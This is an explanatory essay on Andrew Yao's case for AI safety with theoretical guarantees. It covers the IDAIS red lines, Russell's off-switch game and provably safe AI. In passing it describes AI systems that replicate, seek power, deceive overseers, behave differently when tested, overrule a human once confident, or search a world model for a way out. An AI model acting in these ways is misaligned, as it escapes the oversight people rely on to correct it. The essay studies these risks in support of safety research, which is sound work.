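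Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) lists five red lines proposed at the March 2024 Beijing meeting: autonomous replication, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. Fortune (2024) quotes wording that also covers systems able to "improve" autonomously. Several of these abilities would let a system avoid correction. A system that copies itself survives the shutdown of the original, one that gains power can obstruct the people in charge, and one that deceives them can keep them from noticing a problem. The signatories were ruling out the abilities that make losing control dangerous, without waiting to learn whether a system would use them.

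Two months later *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which had first circulated in 2023. Yao is listed third among the paper's 25 authors, after Bengio and Hinton, in the reference in SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control*. Russell, Gao Qiqi and David Krueger are also listed.

In Venice in September 2024, the group turned to enforcement. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), by the research organisation FAR.AI, the group proposed that national authorities agree on emergency plans and on "tripwires", warning thresholds that trigger action. Developers would have to make a high-confidence case for safety before releasing a model above a set capability level, and researchers would develop ways for states to verify one another's claims. According to Safe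 AI Forum's Chinese account, the group acknowledged in its statement that the science needed to control advanced intelligence does not yet exist.

In his own reported remarks, Yao agrees with these texts about the danger but mentions almost none of the specific measures they propose. He asks for better governance in general and basic theory in particular, and says more about private data than about registering models or switching them off. His signature shows that he accepts the stricter measures, but his speeches suggest that they are not his main interest.

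### Misuse first, loss of control later

The joint statement from the fifth dialogue, held in London in April 2026, moved cyberattacks and biological attacks ahead of loss of control. According to 清华大学智能产业研究院, Yao took part and the scientists present signed the statement. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* also reports that the university's experts signed. The signatories expected groups or individuals with minimal resources to gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year, and biological attacks to follow soon after. The statement mentions loss of control only in its last paragraph, among future risks.

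Misuse is in one sense the opposite of losing control, because the attacker's AI does what the attacker wants. But the signatories ranked the dangers by how soon they expect them, and did not withdraw the older warning about loss of control. The two dangers are also related, because an AI that can break into any major operating system for a criminal has an ability it would need to escape its developers.

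Three months later, reporters at WAIC found Yao talking mostly about science and education. According to 王, he said the important question is how people can form better teams with AI tools, and he expected major breakthroughs in education within three to five years. The article also describes "AI scientists" that form hypotheses, design experiments and draw conclusions by themselves, but that phrase comes from a report by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, not from Yao. A passage that seems to paraphrase him describes AI as having changed from a tool into a member of the team. That is a friendlier image than the powerful new species of 2024, but an AI that designs the experiments also does more of the work before anyone can correct it.

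## Yao's case for AI safety with theoretical guarantees

Yao's argument for more safety work starts from a comparison with his own field. According to Jin, he said in July 2025 that safety is becoming more critical as AGI approaches because "it lacks theoretical guarantees", unlike traditional algorithm design. Jin's "it" could mean either AGI or AI safety. In gmt8press' version, "the security of AI" has no guarantee. That reading is easier to defend, since mathematicians have proved many theorems about machine learning, for instance about when training settles on an answer, but none showing that a trained language model will behave safely.

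A *theoretical guarantee* is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property under stated assumptions. Yao's millionaires' problem is a good example.

### What a guarantee looks like

Yao posed the problem in 1982, in *Protocols for Secure Computations*. Call the two rich people Alice and Bob, and assume they have no go-between they both trust. Suppose Alice has *i* million and Bob has *j* million, both whole numbers from 1 to 10. Alice has published an encryption key, so anyone can encrypt a number for her but only she can decrypt it. In slightly simplified form, they proceed like this:

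1. Bob picks a large random number *x*, encrypts it with Alice's key, subtracts *j* from the result and sends her the difference.
2. Alice adds 1 to what she received, then 2, and so on up to 10, and decrypts all ten sums. The *j*th gives *x* and the others give gibberish, but they all look equally random to her, so she learns nothing about *j*.
3. Alice divides the ten results by a large prime number and keeps only the remainders. She leaves the first *i* remainders alone, adds 1 to each of the rest, and sends Bob the list and the prime.
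4. Bob looks at the *j*th entry. If it equals the remainder of his own *x*, Alice is at least as rich as he is. If it is 1 too high, he is richer. He tells her the answer.

If Alice has 7 million and Bob has 4 million, Bob finds the fourth entry unchanged. He learns that Alice has at least 4 million, but not whether she has 4 or 10. Without the remainders, Bob could encrypt the entries again and see which ones she had changed.

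Arithmetic guarantees that the answer is correct for every pair of fortunes. The privacy guarantee assumes that nobody can break the encryption in a feasible amount of time and that both people follow the instructions. Later cryptographers defined precisely what it means for Bob to learn "nothing else": he could have produced whatever he sees during the exchange from his own fortune and the final answer. They also designed protocols that withstand cheating. These proofs cover only the messages exchanged, so they don't rule out Bob photographing Alice's screen.

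Yao returned to cryptography in his July 2026 talk on the limits of AI. As 胡 reports, he said that mathematicians have proved that encryption systems with solid mathematical assumptions, such as ElGamal, resist attack by any computer, including AI. This overstates the result a little, because the proof for ElGamal shows only that an attacker who breaks it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. A large quantum computer could solve that problem. Such guarantees still appeal to someone who worries about machines smarter than people, because greater intelligence doesn't help an attacker as long as the assumption holds.

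### Why a trained network has none

A programmer can prove that her sorting routine will return the same items in the right order for any list, because "sorted" has an exact definition and she chose each step for a reason. Nobody chooses a neural network's steps in this way. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well on examples, and no formula separates a helpful answer from a harmful one. In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), a talk to safety researchers, Stuart Russell compared making such a system safe after it is built to making an alien spaceship safe once it has landed.

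Developers therefore rely on tests, but even a perfect result establishes little about rare failures. If a model fails at an unknown rate *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 10,000 tests, that chance drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.0003, so testers who see no failures can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. At that upper limit, a billion uses would still produce about 300,000 failures. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses, testers would need about three billion tests in a row without a failure.

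While 300,000 bad answers may be tolerable for a model that recommends recipes, a single failure could be too many for one that could help somebody make a pathogen.

Even this modest bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. Attackers don't choose their requests at random, and they can repeat any that work. Sifakis told Wu that it is hard to build a theory of which dangerous situations tests must cover for cars on open roads. He added that self-driving cars sometimes handle situations people find hard and fail in ones people find easy. Testers who concentrate on what looks difficult to them may therefore miss situations in which the cars fail.

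The bound also fails if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. A proof avoids this weakness because it covers every input, including those the model classifies as unmonitored.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

In his June 2025 talk at Tsinghua, Yao listed AGI with mathematically provable safety as one of his remedies. Russell, who helped him found the IDAIS meetings, has worked for years on what he calls *provably beneficial* AI, so the idea did not originate with Yao. Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes provably beneficial systems as those whose actions people can bound and control using mathematical guarantees.

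Russell replaces the usual design, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective, with an *assistance game*. The machine has to serve a person's interests but doesn't know exactly what they are, so it learns about them from what the person does. In his 2024 talk, he said that a machine that solves this game will defer to people, leave alone the parts of the world it is unsure about, and willingly let people switch it off.

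A small example, in the style of the "off-switch game" that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed in 2016, shows why. A machine estimates that an action has an 80 percent chance of being worth +10 to its user and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it first lets the user decide, and the user blocks the action whenever it would do harm, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The machine therefore does better by leaving the user in control of the off switch, even without being ordered to. By contrast, the system in the earlier argument about control gained nothing from being stopped, because its only objective was to finish its task.

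The result depends on the user choosing sensibly. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring to her is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is better than acting only while *e* is below one third. If the machine learns more and becomes 99 percent sure that the action is good, deferring is better only if she errs less than about 2 percent of the time. As the machine understands her better, less human error is enough to make overruling her look worthwhile, which is a difficulty for a method intended for machines smarter than people.

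Russell lists human error among the problems still to be solved. He also wants to prevent a machine from satisfying people's preferences by manipulating them, which he considers one of the major philosophical problems in the field. By 2024 his team had scaled the method up to the video game Minecraft, but he said it was some distance from replacing ChatGPT.

### Programs that come with proofs

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark of MIT and Steve Omohundro, who runs Beneficial AI Research, propose building AGIs and proving that the finished systems meet requirements set by people. They call this the only path that guarantees control. Bayesian Investor's *Provably Safe AI* (2023) gives the main steps. Developers build trustworthy AIs that can find and check proofs. They also specify the safety properties that every AI should have, and train powerful neural networks as usual. They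 then use interpretability tools, which analyse a network's inner workings, to translate what the networks have learned into ordinary software. Finally, the proof-finding AIs prove that this software has the required properties.

Tegmark showed a miniature version in a talk reposted by Kekenet, a Chinese site for learners of English. His team trained a network to add binary numbers. A second AI tool extracted the method the network had learned and wrote it as a short Python program. The verification tool Dafny then proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers that never appeared in training, so people can use the program instead of the network.

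The plan works because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The AI that writes the program can be brilliant and untrustworthy, as long as a small, simple checker examines the proof. Tegmark (2025) says in *Provably Safe AI* that the checking takes just 300 lines of Python. In his 2024 talk, Russell described a related technique from the 1990s called proof-carrying code, in which a computer runs software only if it arrives with a valid proof that it is safe. He also suggested "formal oracles", AIs whose only job is to choose the next valid step in a mathematical argument, so they can report only true consequences of what people have told them.

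Others share Yao's interest in this work. Dawn Song of Berkeley called for "provable guarantees" at a forum in Shanghai the day after Yao's 2024 keynote, according to Concordia AI. The British research agency ARIA argued for funding such work in *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024). According to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a 2025 paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory cites the *Guaranteed Safe AI* programme, a broader version of the idea, in its opening paragraph.

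### Can anyone define harm?

A proof needs an exact statement to prove, and nobody has a formal definition of harm. Russell concedes that "safe is too general a property to define" because it varies with context and culture. He proposes that developers prove only that their systems won't cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons.

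This helps, but some of his examples are easier to formalise than others. Operating systems already track permission to copy a file, so a programmer can state that rule exactly. Whether a paragraph about fermentation amounts to advice on weapons depends on what it means and who is reading it. Deception is similarly hard to formalise, because nobody can yet write a formula for what a person or a model believes.

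### Does the proof hold in the world?

In an earlier talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark asked for more than a proof about software. He wanted proof that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. But a mathematician can prove things only about a description of the world, and the description may be wrong. For example, engineers might prove that a laboratory robot can't release a pathogen as long as a valve stays shut. If the valve rusts and the pathogen gets out, the theorem is still true, because it covers only the case where the valve stays shut.

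In the comments on Peter's *Provably Safe AI*, one of the proposal's authors replies that cryptographic hardware, combined with proof checking, can make even powerful systems obey the rules people choose. This approach would make the machine match its description more closely, but it does less to ensure that everything the machine affects matches its description.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, proposes a more flexible approach that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Since the world model can include uncertainty, the verifier may only have to prove that the probability of harm stays below some limit. In the laboratory example, the model would include the chance that the valve fails. This is an improvement because engineers can measure how often valves fail and correct the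 model. But if they have left out a second door, the calculated probability will be too low, and a clever system looking for a way out has an incentive to find that door.

### Do proofs scale?

In the 2017 paper *Reluplex*, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved safety properties of neural networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 neurons, compared with millions in a large language model. Each neuron was either on or off, which allows up to 2^300 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The method worked because it could rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. The researchers also had clear properties to prove, about what the network should advise when another aircraft is in a given position.

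Tegmark replies that people should verify the programs AI writes, not the network that writes them. In his 2025 talk, he reported that AI could produce code together with a valid proof 82 percent of the time in Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean, and his team was applying the approach to the messaging app Signal. A failed attempt does little harm because the checker rejects it. However, it is unclear how much of what a language model does could ever become a short program. Comforting a friend, for example, has no exact rule like the one for addition. Tegmark conjectures that people can extract a larger share of a network's knowledge as the network becomes more intelligent, but he has not proved it.

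Russell instead argued in his 2024 talk that if nobody can make high-confidence statements about large networks, the companies have chosen the wrong technology. As an analogy, he imagined an aviation industry that had bred ever larger birds to carry passengers, then complained that regulators wanted impossible proofs of safety. At the 2025 conference where Yao gave his interview, Russell similarly asked developers to put safety ahead of a race to build black boxes (Jin (2025), in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*). But no one has yet built a provable alternative with comparable abilities, so following his advice now would mean giving up a great deal of useful AI.

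### What machine-written proofs change

The "birds" have since become very good at writing proofs. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 percent in one year. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a very long proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

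This greatly weakens the objection about scale, at least where labour was the main obstacle. Proving the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, took experts roughly twenty person-years in the 2000s. If AI can do such work with little human labour, developers could replace much of the software that confines AI systems with proved versions. The approach also suits deceptive models, because checking a proof doesn't depend on its author's honesty. In the discussion after his 2026 talk, Yao advised scientists to treat AI as a partner that may make mistakes and to build mechanisms that filter them out, as proof checkers do for mathematics and code.

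The success does not show that anyone can prove a large network safe. The network may be unsafe, in which case no proof exists. There is also a limit similar to one Yao discussed in the talk. He pointed out that AI, like any computer, can't solve the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. A related theorem, published by Henry Rice in 1953, rules out a general method for deciding whether a program will behave in a given way. A safety inspector can avoid this limit by rejecting every program that comes without a proof, but will then reject some harmless ones too.

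The objections about defining harm and describing the world remain almost entirely unanswered. The Riemann hypothesis has had an exact statement since 1859, and it concerns numbers, which don't change as physical things do. A mathematician can read that short statement and check that a proof addresses it. A specification of safe behaviour for an AGI might run to thousands of pages, and if an untrustworthy AI helps to write it, a flawless proof could establish the wrong property. People would have to understand the specification themselves, even if they left the proof to the AI.
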